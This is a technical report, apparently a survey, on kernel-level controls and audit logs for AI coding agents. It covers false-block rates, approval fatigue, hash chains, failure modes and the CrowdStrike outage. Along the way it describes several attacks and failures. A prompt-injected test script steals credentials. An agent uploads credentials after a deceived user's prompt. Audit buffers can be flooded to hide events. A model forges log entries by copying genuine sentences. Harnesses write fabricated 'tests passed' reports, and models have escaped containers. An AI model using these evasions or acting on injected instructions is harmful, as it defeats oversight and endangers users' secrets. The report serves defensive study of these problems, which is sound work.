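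Rules that are too narrow miss violations. The researchers showed the translating model each missed violation and let it revise the rule once. With the revised rules, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 missed violations correctly. However, the model had already been told what went wrong in those traces. The researchers also don't report running the revised rules on the compliant traces, so the revisions may have caused new false blocks.

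#### What explanations change

With explanations, ActPlane detected 88 violations, and the judge counted 86 of them (97.7 percent) as successfully handled. Without explanations, it detected 86, and the judge counted only 27 (31.4 percent) as successfully handled.

An agent that receives only "operation not permitted" may conclude that a file has the wrong settings and look for a way around the problem. A message such as "run the tests, then commit" identifies the rule and gives the agent a next step.

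The scoring also favours explanations. Under its instructions, the judge credits a control if the agent learns of the violation and may try to comply, even if it never finishes the task. The 97.7 percent is therefore closer to the share of agents that learned of the violation than to the share that fixed the problem. The 87 misses without explanations also don't necessarily mean that 87 forbidden actions took effect.

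The scoring method probably also explains why ActPlane was judged to have interfered in 18 compliant traces when it gave explanations and in only one when it didn't. Removing an explanation doesn't make a rule narrower, so the engine presumably still matched many of the same legitimate actions. But the judge counted any warning shown to the agent as wrongful interference, and most rule clauses in the translation trial only sent a warning. Without the message, such a rule has no visible effect, and the trace counts as correct. If so, turning off the messages mostly hid the faulty rules. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

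In a smaller test on complete coding tasks, Zheng and colleagues chose 21 tasks with requirements the kernel could check from a benchmark of 217. With ActPlane, scores rose by 9.9 points for following the user's request, 9.7 for implementation and testing, and only 2.8 for compliance. A second agent revised the rules 110 times during the tasks, so the result doesn't show how a fixed set of rules would perform.

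### Preventing harm the user asked for

Zheng and colleagues also tested kernel rules that a language model wrote in advance for 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Completing any of these tasks causes harm, such as leaked credentials or altered financial records.

Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented the harm in 78 of these (74 percent) and missed 28. The misses were of three kinds:

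- The harm was in a message, which left nothing for a kernel rule to match.
- The agent wrote harmful content to a file it was allowed to change.
- The harm took place inside another service, for example when the agent uploaded a file or changed a database there.

In the last group, the language model had written a suitable rule, but the agent caused the same harm by a route that ActPlane's hooks didn't cover.

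Rules also fired on 16 percent of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without ActPlane, or about 41 of 255. The researchers attribute this to legitimate operations that resembled forbidden ones. The experiment gives no false-block rate for ordinary office work, because every task in it was a request for something harmful.

These requests also gave the rule writer unusually good information, since the description often named the file or command that would do the damage. In the test-script example, the user only asks for a bug fix, so a rule writer would have to protect the cloud credentials without any hint that they were at risk.

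### How small error rates add up

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so even a rare error is likely to occur eventually. If each call has probability *p* of a false block and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* calls is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every call goes through. The table applies the formula to three measured rates.

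| Event | Rate per harmless call | At least once in 40 calls | At least once in 400 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer makes a tool call fail | 0.25% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Code's classifier blocks an action | 0.4% | 15% | 80% |
| AgentBouncer refuses some part of a tool call | 3.42% | 75% | Almost 100% |

AgentBouncer's 0.25 percent figure covers only false blocks that made the whole tool call fail. Even a 40-call task will probably have a false block if every wrongly refused system call counts as one.

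Errors often aren't independent. AgentBouncer stores its refusals, so a wrong refusal applies to every identical request for the rest of the run. This clustering makes the formula overstate how many tasks have a false block, but an affected task may have several.

Rates per run and rates per action are not directly comparable. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that fire on 29.3 percent of harmless runs, while AgentBouncer's rate is 3.42 percent per action. If each run had 40 independent actions, a rate of only 0.9 percent per action, lower than AgentBouncer's, would produce the 29.3 percent figure.

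An agent can still complete a task after a legitimate action is blocked. With AgentBouncer, the agent solved about as many problems as it did unsupervised. *AgentGuard* (2026), a system that learns rules from faulty runs of coding agents, wrongly refused actions in 58 of 300 runs, and the share of runs in which the agent completed the legitimate work fell from 49 to 42 percent. That drop could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a drop of as much as 17 percentage points.

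Misses add up in the same way. If a control misses 17 percent of dangerous actions, an agent that makes five independent attempts has a 61 percent chance of getting at least one through. A control should therefore limit how often an agent can retry after a refusal.

### Asking a person

Claude Code's auto mode stops relying on its classifier and asks the user to approve actions after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks through false blocks alone. Three in a row could come much sooner if the agent kept retrying the same legitimate command.

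Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 percent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything out of habit.

A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same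 commands.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published this result, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own machines, so the refusal rate in normal use may well be higher than 13.6 percent. Still, the decline over a session suggests that the fiftieth approval is less reliable than the first.

An independent study, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew about security incidents approved actions this way more often, so that knowledge didn't appear to help. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentage may not hold for other developers.

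For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a tired user may have stopped reading. They also cite an experiment with 113 participants in which people explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

Inattention is only one reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` or `./run_tests.sh` doesn't show what the script will do, so even an attentive developer would probably approve the malicious test run.

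#### Asking less often

Fixed limits enforced by the operating system can reduce how often an agent must ask for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets Claude Code's commands change files only in the project directory and connect only to approved servers. Commands within those limits run without a prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent.

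Users who see fewer prompts should be able to give each one more attention, although Anthropic doesn't report whether they caught more dangerous commands. The limits also require maintenance, because a tool that needs a new server or a file outside the project won't work until someone grants it access.

Such limits can also protect users who have been deceived. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to upload cloud credentials. Claude uploaded them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a check against the user's wishes would not have flagged the upload. A rule that denied Claude access to the credentials would have prevented it.

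### Trying rules in record-only mode

Teams usually find false blocks before they disrupt anyone by running new rules in record-only mode. The control checks each action and logs what it would have refused, but allows everything. This is called permissive mode in SELinux and complain mode in AppArmor. The team collects the log over days or weeks, narrows the rules that matched legitimate work, then turns on enforcement.

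This would suit ActPlane's overly broad rules. If a rule meant for the main branch matched every push, the log would soon fill with pushes to other branches. ActPlane's `notify` response differs slightly, because the agent receives the message and may change its behaviour.

Someone still has to decide which of the recorded matches are false. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a control that checks tool calls against formally written rules. In one set of harmless runs, it blocked 15,291 calls, but 62 percent of them lacked authority or approval, which the researchers expected because the agent had read-only access. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of the rules' quality until someone has reviewed the refused calls.

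A trial with no false matches can also be misleading. If a rule matches none of 1,000 independent legitimate actions, its false-block rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a 400-action task would have a 70 percent chance of at least one false block. A trial in March may also miss a script the company runs only at the end of the year.

Record-only mode cannot show how an agent would respond to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. The agent might follow an explanation, retry the same command repeatedly or find another route that no rule covers. One refusal can also cause many later failures. In every harmless run of its live medical tests, *LEANGUARD* refused to let the agent register the patient, and most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. In record-only mode, the registration would have succeeded, and the log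 would not have shown those failures.

The log is even less useful for finding missed violations, because it contains only the actions that matched a rule. If no rule covers the helper file's upload, the trial will show no violation even though the upload sends the credentials off the machine. A team can look for misses by planting fake credentials and running a test script that tries to steal them. It can also enforce a few rules from the start where a false block is unlikely and a miss would do serious harm, such as a ban on reading private SSH keys during test runs.

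## What kind of evidence each control leaves

Suppose a thief uses the stolen cloud credentials a month after the test run, and the developer's employer, the cloud company and an insurer disagree about who is responsible. None of them watched the run, so they depend on the records that the controls left behind. Four properties determine how useful those records are:

- **Integrity.** Nobody has altered the entries since the logging program wrote them.
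- **Completeness.** Every relevant event has an entry.
- **Attribution.** The entries identify the agent, the task and the person behind each action.
- **Meaning.** The entries explain why the action took place, such as which request it served.

| Record | Integrity | Completeness | Attribution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Weak, unless someone else holds a copy or a check code | Tool calls, but not what their child processes do | The session, and often the user | The task, the model's replies and the tool calls |
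| Kernel record | An agent without administrator rights cannot alter it | Every operation at the monitored hooks, unless events are lost | The process and user account, and the agent if the control tracks ancestry | Only the operation itself |
| Record of refusals | Depends on where the control stores it | Only attempts that the control refused | The process, and the task if the control tracks it | The rule, and sometimes a judge's reasons |

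### How a hash chain protects a log

A hash function turns any text into a short code. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and with a modern function nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on its own text and on the code before it:

h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

H is the hash function, e₁ to e₃ are the entries, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. For the test-script attack, the chain might look like this, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

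| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell started `run_tests.sh` | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Python opened the credentials file | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | Python connected to an outside server | b04a | 29f6 |

To check the log, an auditor recalculates every code from the first entry onwards. Suppose someone has changed entry 2 to "Python opened a test file":

1. The auditor calculates a different code for entry 2, which no longer matches the stored b04a.
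2. If the forger has also replaced b04a, entry 3 fails the check, because 29f6 depends on b04a.
3. If the forger has recalculated entry 3 as well, the whole chain passes. Only someone who kept the original 29f6 can detect the change.

A hash chain therefore needs a copy of its latest code somewhere the forger can't reach. Without that copy, someone could also delete entry 3 undetected, because entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logger that periodically publishes such codes on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on artificial agent workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering.

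The problem is harder if the logging program never writes entry 2, because it then calculates the code for the connection directly from 7c1e and produces a valid chain of two entries. Publishing the latest code doesn't help, because that code already belongs to the incomplete log. A hash chain can prove that nobody changed the entries, but not that every event has an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and warn that once an attacker controls the machine, the chain protects only older entries.

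Digital signatures have the same weakness. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that signs the record of a whole agent session. It detected all three kinds of tampering tested, but anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record. The system captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. But its records contained, on average, only 65 percent of everything the ten test scenarios were meant to record, because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event.

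### What an auditor can conclude

Companies make broad claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records to check it against, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The evidence may then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

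In a hypothetical case, a company claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. The agent's log is signed and passes every check. It lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

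The general argument compares two possible histories of the month, *w*₁ and *w*₂. In both, the agent sends two approved emails and logs them. In *w*₂ it also sends an unapproved one and leaves it out of the log. If L(*w*) is the log that results from history *w*, then:

L(*w*₁) = L(*w*₂)

The company's claim is true in *w*₁ and false in *w*₂, but an auditor who has only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in *w*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature check passes in both cases.

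Contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it, because one proven violation is enough, even if half the log is missing. To support a claim, an auditor needs a record that would have included any violation and that neither the agent nor the team running it can change. For example, a complete kernel record could support the claim that no process started by the agent opened the credentials file in October, but a harness log could not, because it contains only the tool call.

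The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate, which an auditor would have to establish separately. Zhao did not test the method on real audits.

### The omission experiment

As evidence that a valid log may still be false, Zhao cites a preprint in which a hash chain kept by the harness revealed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. That preprint is by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They used aider, an open-source coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, and added a hash chain to its log. Extra code then made aider write a false record while it worked:

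- In 14 runs, the code left the model's first reply out of the log.
- In the other 14, it added a paragraph at the end, in which the agent supposedly reported that it had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

A proxy between aider and the model copied every request and reply into a separate log, which also recorded program starts and file changes. After each run, a script compared the two logs. Text found only in the outside log was an omission from aider's log, and text found only in aider's log was a fabrication. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods and reported nothing on 28 ordinary aider runs, while aider's own hash chain passed its check every time.

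The hash chain could not detect these changes because it only detects edits made after an entry is in the log, and this log was false from the start. The experiment illustrates this limit but doesn't measure how often harnesses write false logs.

Dai and colleagues also found omissions nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one other kind of rejection, the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls the model had made. The harness never executed the rejected calls, so these omissions hide only what the model attempted, not anything that happened on the machine.

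In a more demanding test, the researchers set the comparison rules before the runs began, then altered one item in each of 66 finished logs from three harnesses. The comparison found 64 of the alterations, and its check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. A language model that knew the rules then tried to add text that would escape detection. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 in which it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. A small fix allowed the check to catch the copied sentences, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 genuine logs from another harness.

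Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. Given 115 altered logs and their originals, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49 percent of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent.

A kernel record alone would not have been enough either, because it would have contained no trace of the model's reply that was missing in the omission runs. The absence of a test process could still have cast doubt on the fabricated report. In another of the researchers' tests, the process record was more useful than the copied traffic. They made a harness change a failing test result to a passing one before the model or the log received it, so the copied traffic contained the same false result. The process record still held the test program's exit code, which exposed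 the false result in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

An outside log also has an owner who could falsify it. Dai and colleagues assume the operator is honest, but they compared the outside log with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all 708 matched exactly. Few organisations could currently make this comparison. The researchers also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

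### Missing events in kernel records

Kernel records can be incomplete even if nobody tampers with them. When the ring buffer is full, new events are lost, but the operations still go ahead. To prevent this, the kernel would have to delay each operation until the buffer had room.

*Ellipsis* (2022) measured such losses with software that controls a small drone. The software ran its control loop 100 to 400 times a second while Linux Audit, the operating system's standard logging facility, recorded its system calls. Linux Audit lost events at every speed above 100 loops a second, because this one program's ordinary work overflowed the audit buffer even with its size set to 50K. The researchers' own logging system lost none.

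An attacker can also cause an overflow deliberately. The helper file could be written to open thousands of harmless files just before the credentials file, so that the event showing the credentials file being opened might be lost. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) proposes giving each thread its own buffer, so that one busy program cannot crowd out events from the others.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) reports that earlier work on reconstructing attacks from kernel records mostly assumed that the capture was accurate and complete. It found one earlier system whose evaluation covered the availability of capture, and none whose evaluation covered integrity or completeness.

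ContractWarden counts the events it loses. Its buffer holds 256 KiB, or about 2,000 entries if each takes 128 bytes. The count shows how many events are missing but not what they were. If it is zero, an auditor can treat the record as complete for the events that ContractWarden is designed to log. If any events are missing, one of them could be a theft, so the claim that no theft took place becomes undecidable.

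ContractWarden's hook returns its error code whether or not the log buffer has room to record the refusal. An attacker who floods the buffer might therefore keep a blocked attempt out of the log, but could not make the attempt succeed. A control could instead refuse any operation it can't record, which would keep the record complete but let anyone able to fill the buffer stop all work on the machine.

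The count stayed at zero in all 570 runs of ContractWarden's security tests and in all 210 sessions of its background program during the speed comparison with ActPlane. None of the 19 security tests tries to overflow the buffer, so these results don't show how much activity the buffer can handle.

### Who acted, and why

Kernel records contain far more detail than harness logs. Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, claims that the kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent logs. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the claim from a product announcement but doesn't say which agents or tasks Sysdig measured. The ratio would vary greatly with the task. Even an innocent test command starts a shell, a script and Python, so a seven-to-one ratio wouldn't mean that agents hide six of every seven actions.

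The extra detail doesn't show whether the agent or the developer was responsible, because the kernel records the developer's user account whichever of them started the test run. A control can tell the two apart by tracking which processes descend from the agent. ContractWarden also gives each task an identifier that it never reuses.

Identifying the person who approved an action is harder. Zhao distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's chat window, which the agent's own software records, from a permission that a separate authorization server issues for a particular recipient and attachment. For one email in the invented case, the agent's log contained a confirmation under the user's name, but the server had no matching permission, so the email broke the policy. Even a valid permission would not prove that the user understood what the agent was about to send.

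To preserve more of the context, Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight kinds of information about each action:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had used
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- any other agent that delegated the work

When the researchers searched these fields for policy checks, every result was relevant, compared with 1.3 percent of results from a plain text search. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and may contain private information.

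AgentSight recovers some of this context from outside the harness by matching the model's replies to system events. But a record of what influenced an action doesn't show whether the action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for agent traces in general. If a web page told an agent to read the cloud credentials, a good trace would connect the page to the read, but only the user's request could show whether the agent had a legitimate reason for it.

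### What a refusal proves

If a rule stops the helper file from opening the credentials, an accurate record proves that a process started by the agent tried to open them, but it is much weaker evidence of the purpose. Programs that use cloud services often look for a credentials file automatically, so a harmless test library could produce the same entry. An upload of the credentials to an unknown server would have distinguished theft from a routine lookup, but the blocked process has no credentials to upload.

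Intervening later provides better evidence at a greater risk:

| Control's response | What the record can establish | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the read | A process tried to open the credentials | None to the credentials |
| Allow the read and refuse the connection | The process read them, then tried to reach an unknown server | They may leave by a route the control doesn't cover |
| Allow the read and hold the upload | The destination, and the data if the control can decrypt it | The same, and the control may release the upload by mistake |
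| Record everything and refuse nothing | The completed theft | The attacker has the credentials |

A company can avoid much of this trade-off by blocking the read, keeping a copy of the script and rerunning it on an isolated machine with fake credentials. AgentSpy audits suspicious skills in a similar way. The second run may still differ from the first, for example if the attacker's server has gone offline or the script detects the test environment.

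A process's behavior after a refusal is also evidence. A test library that fails to find credentials will probably continue with the tests, while a malicious program might try the SSH keys and then the browser's saved passwords. Killing the process at the first refusal prevents those further attempts, so the record ends with the first attempt, which is the most ambiguous.

Even a completed theft would not prove what the model intended. In the test-script example, an attacker wrote the helper file and the model may never have read it. The record could show that the code was malicious, but not that the model or the user knew it.

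A list of refusals also omits any harm that the control allowed. If the helper file read a second copy of the credentials that no rule covered, the list might include the one blocked read but not the successful theft. To investigate such a case, a company would also need a record of the operations that the control allowed.

### The European logging duty

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system poses a risk and monitor it once it is in use. According to Zhao, this duty currently applies from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Running commands doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, so an ordinary coding agent would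 usually fall outside this duty.

Article 12 doesn't require a particular logging technology, but a kernel record alone probably wouldn't be enough for most high-risk uses. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants. The kernel would record that it opened their applications and exchanged encrypted data with a model provider, but not which applicants it placed last. Someone investigating possible discrimination would need the rankings, which only the application can log. Technical standards may make the requirements more precise. An international standard on AI logging was in its final draft in late September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

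A harness log that includes the agent's decisions would come closer to meeting the duty. But Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to prove that its agent never sent an applicant's data to an outside server.

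## What kernel enforcement cannot see, and what happens when it fails

A kernel control can prevent harm only when the harm depends on an operation that reaches one of its hooks. The theft in the test-script example depends on such an operation, because the helper file has to open the credentials on the developer's machine. But agents also act inside remote services, write text, and send requests to programs that started before the agents did.

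### Harm that no hook can identify

Suppose an agent is given a cloud credential to deploy the login fix, and it deletes the production database by mistake. The deletion happens on the cloud company's machines. The local kernel handles only a connection to a permitted server and some encrypted data, as it would for a harmless status query. Blocking the connection would also prevent the deployment.

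The cloud service can distinguish the two requests because it must decrypt them and carry them out. A developer can therefore give the agent a scoped credential, which allows only particular actions on particular resources, and the service will refuse the deletion no matter which program sends it. Errico warns that agents often have far more authority than they need, for example when a calendar integration has administrator rights over a whole workspace. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also refuse the request, but someone has to write rules for each service, and the proxy can't stop a thief who uses the credential from another machine.

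The LSM hook that checks writes cannot detect harm in the contents of a file, because it receives the file and the type of access but not the text. An agent might write a login function that accepts any password, or put a false figure in a financial report. In either case, the kernel handles a write to a file that the agent has permission to change. ActPlane missed this kind of harm in its tests on workplace tasks. Software tests, a code scanner or a colleague can find the faulty function after the agent writes it and before anyone merges it into the main project, but an email needs review before the agent sends it.

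A permitted program can also produce a forbidden result. An agent may need a database client to run its tests, and the same client can empty a table. The client only sends a line of text to the database server, which then changes its own data files, as it does in normal operation. Rules for the agent's processes don't normally apply to that server. The simplest remedy is to give the agent a read-only database account or a disposable copy of the data.

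Even labels miss some data flows. A process that has read a secret can pass on information by creating or not creating a file, without copying any of the secret into it. *ContractWarden* excludes such implicit flows from its scope, along with some types of devices and interprocess communication. The researchers suggest combining their system with a container or Landlock, to limit the agent's overall access, and with a control in the harness that can interpret the task.

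### A sound kernel and an agent without administrator rights

ContractWarden's protection holds only if the kernel works correctly and the agent cannot change it. *ContractWarden* therefore assumes that the task has no root (Linux administrator) access and no right to manage the kernel. A process with those rights could remove the rules or alter the stored labels. Developers sometimes grant these rights for convenience, for example by letting an agent run administrator commands without a password.

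A flaw in the kernel can give an ordinary process the same power. Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* reports that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July 2026, and suggests that AI tools found them. The number overstates the danger, because the project assigns a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Still, an attacker needs only one flaw that works on the target machine. Containers share the host's kernel, so they share its flaws. Capable models have broken out of containers in tests.

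When an agent runs in a separate virtual machine, a monitor on the host keeps working even if the agent uses such a flaw to take over the virtual machine's kernel. To reach the monitor, the agent would need a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine.

The virtual machine doesn't limit what the agent can do with a credential. If the cloud credential is inside the virtual machine, the agent can delete the production database as easily as it could from the host. It is safer to keep the credential on the host, where a proxy adds it to requests it has approved.

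### Shirudo

Administrators fix known flaws by installing patches, but OpenAI notes that testing and deploying a patch can take days or weeks. In November 2026, Cisco (2026) and OpenAI launched Shirudo, an open-source project intended to protect running Linux systems during that time. It uses temporary programs called shields:

1. A security team, with the help of AI agents, writes a shield that blocks the behaviour an exploit depends on.
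2. The team tests the shield against the exploit and against legitimate traffic. It can first run the shield in record-only mode.
3. An operator approves the shield. The host checks its cryptographic signature before loading it.
4. The shield takes effect without a restart. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) supports a record of which shields the host has loaded or removed.
5. The administrator installs the patch when it is ready and removes the shield.

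This could shorten the time during which an agent could use a known kernel flaw to get around the rules. Linuxiac lists sandboxing AI agents among the project's intended uses.

The main published test involved a flaw in Java, so it is not evidence that the technique works on kernel flaws. In that test, OpenAI's Codex wrote a shield that added an input check to a text decoder in a running Elasticsearch server, and the shield rejected the malicious input. Cisco reports a second success against a flaw in PHP, another programming language. On kernel flaws, *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF* summarises a 2026 talk by John Fastabend about Cisco's work and concludes that the technique won't be fully effective until the kernel has more hooks.

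Shirudo also has practical limits. In *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security*, Cruzado describes it as pre-release software that needs a specially patched kernel and a TPM 2.0 chip. The security tools Tetragon and Falco cannot load their eBPF programs on a host where Shirudo enforces its controls. ContractWarden and ActPlane also load eBPF programs, so they might have the same problem. A shield can also only block a flaw that somebody has already found.

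### Failing open and failing closed

A checker can be slow, crash or have the wrong settings. When a control cannot check an action, it fails open if it lets the action go ahead, and fails closed if it refuses the action or keeps it waiting. One system can do both, depending on what goes wrong.

| Failure | System | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The rules don't install correctly | ContractWarden | The task never starts |
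| A contract needs more than 4,096 entries | ContractWarden | The system rejects the contract |
| A new file lies too many directories deep | ContractWarden | The directory's rule doesn't apply |
| Audits of a process use up their time limit | AgentSentinel | Later actions go ahead, with only a record |
| The judge gives an unreadable answer | Kairos | The system refuses the action |
| The supervising process has exited | Seccomp user notification | The system call fails with an error |
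| The security program misses a deadline | Apple's Endpoint Security | macOS kills the security program |

ContractWarden's gate is the clearest example of failing closed. In 30 test runs covering six faults, including invalid contracts, the agent's command never started.

ContractWarden is less strict once a task is running. If an operator changes several rules at once, a process that opens files during the change may encounter a mix of old and new rules. The researchers propose preparing the full new set separately and then switching to it in one step.

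To protect the computer from slow security programs, macOS kills any that misses the deadline for its reply. Until the program restarts, it can't refuse anything. A product that consults a language model should therefore send a default reply shortly before the deadline. Its developer has to decide in advance whether that reply allows or refuses the action.

A crash can remove a Linux control without any visible error, because the kernel normally detaches an eBPF program from an LSM hook when the process that loaded it exits. Developers can prevent this by pinning the program, which tells the kernel to keep it. However, programs that outlive their loader can interfere with a restart. *CCAaaS* (2026) describes a system that manages network traffic in Meta's data centres. When its user-space process ended, its eBPF objects stayed in the kernel, and the restarted process could not load new ones.

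An operating-system update can also disable a control. After changes to the kernel's checks on eBPF programs, older versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon security software could no longer isolate a machine from the network, according to Red Hat's *Falcon Sensor pre-7.23 Fails Network Containment on RHEL9.6 and RHEL10*. A team that didn't check that the isolation had worked might have left an attacker connected.

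Failing closed is usually the better choice for an agent's own processes. The task usually just doesn't start or a command returns an error, and someone can try again. Applying the same policy to every process on the machine could block the programs an administrator needs to repair the control. Failing closed can also be the wrong choice for an agent. Stopping one halfway through restoring a hospital's servers, for example, may do more harm than the action the control failed to check.

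### The CrowdStrike outage

A fault in privileged security code can also stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many of these devices ran critical services. Gregg's *No More Blue Fridays* (2024) lists hospitals, airlines, banks and grocery stores among those affected.

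Falcon includes a driver in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike updates the driver's detection rules separately from its code. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a simple mismatch:

1. In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the code never had to read it.
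3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value for the 21st input. The program that validated new rules also assumed there were 21 inputs, so it accepted the rule.
4. The driver tried to read the missing value, reached past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

If an ordinary program accesses invalid memory, the operating system can end that program and continue, but the same error in the kernel normally stops the whole system. Falcon's driver starts early to detect malware that runs during startup, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

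Microsoft's certification process had tested the driver, but only with the rule files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike classed the new file as configuration data rather than code. Controls on agents could have the same problem, especially if a language model writes new rules for every task, because each new rule might run kernel code that no earlier rule had used.

The outage is strong evidence that small mistakes in the kernel can have very large effects, but it doesn't prove that security products must leave the kernel. CrowdStrike could have prevented this crash by checking the length of the list and limited the damage by sending the update to a few machines first. It added both measures afterwards. By 29 July, about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online.

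### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft met with security companies in September 2024 to discuss alternatives. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a new platform that would let antivirus and similar products run in user mode, like ordinary applications. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft also required companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

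The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), products can use it to receive notice of activity in files, processes and the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings, and to block some of that activity. The platform also covers the Object Manager, which manages Windows' internal resources. Because Windows handles the interaction with the kernel, companies can move complicated code, such as the part that interprets detection rules, into a process that can crash without stopping the machine. Windows also has ways to recover if a product or one of its rules causes problems during startup.

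The move has only begun. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release their first products on the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's Defender is due to enter preview. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests the company will keep its driver.

IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* lists four kinds of activity for the first version. Network connections are not among them, so a product would need another mechanism to stop the helper file's upload. The article also notes that a security process in user mode can still hang, slow the computer or apply the wrong rules. The platform makes a crash less damaging, but developers still have to decide whether a failed check should allow or refuse an action.

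### How far eBPF's safety checks help

In response to the outage, Gregg proposed replacing such kernel code with eBPF programs. He predicted that bad software updates would then no longer crash computers. Before Linux loads an eBPF program, a component called the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every input (*Keel*, 2026).

This is a good answer to the particular mistake in Falcon. The verifier would reject a program that could read past the end of a list, so developers would have to add the missing length check before the program could run. But Gregg's broader prediction is too strong.

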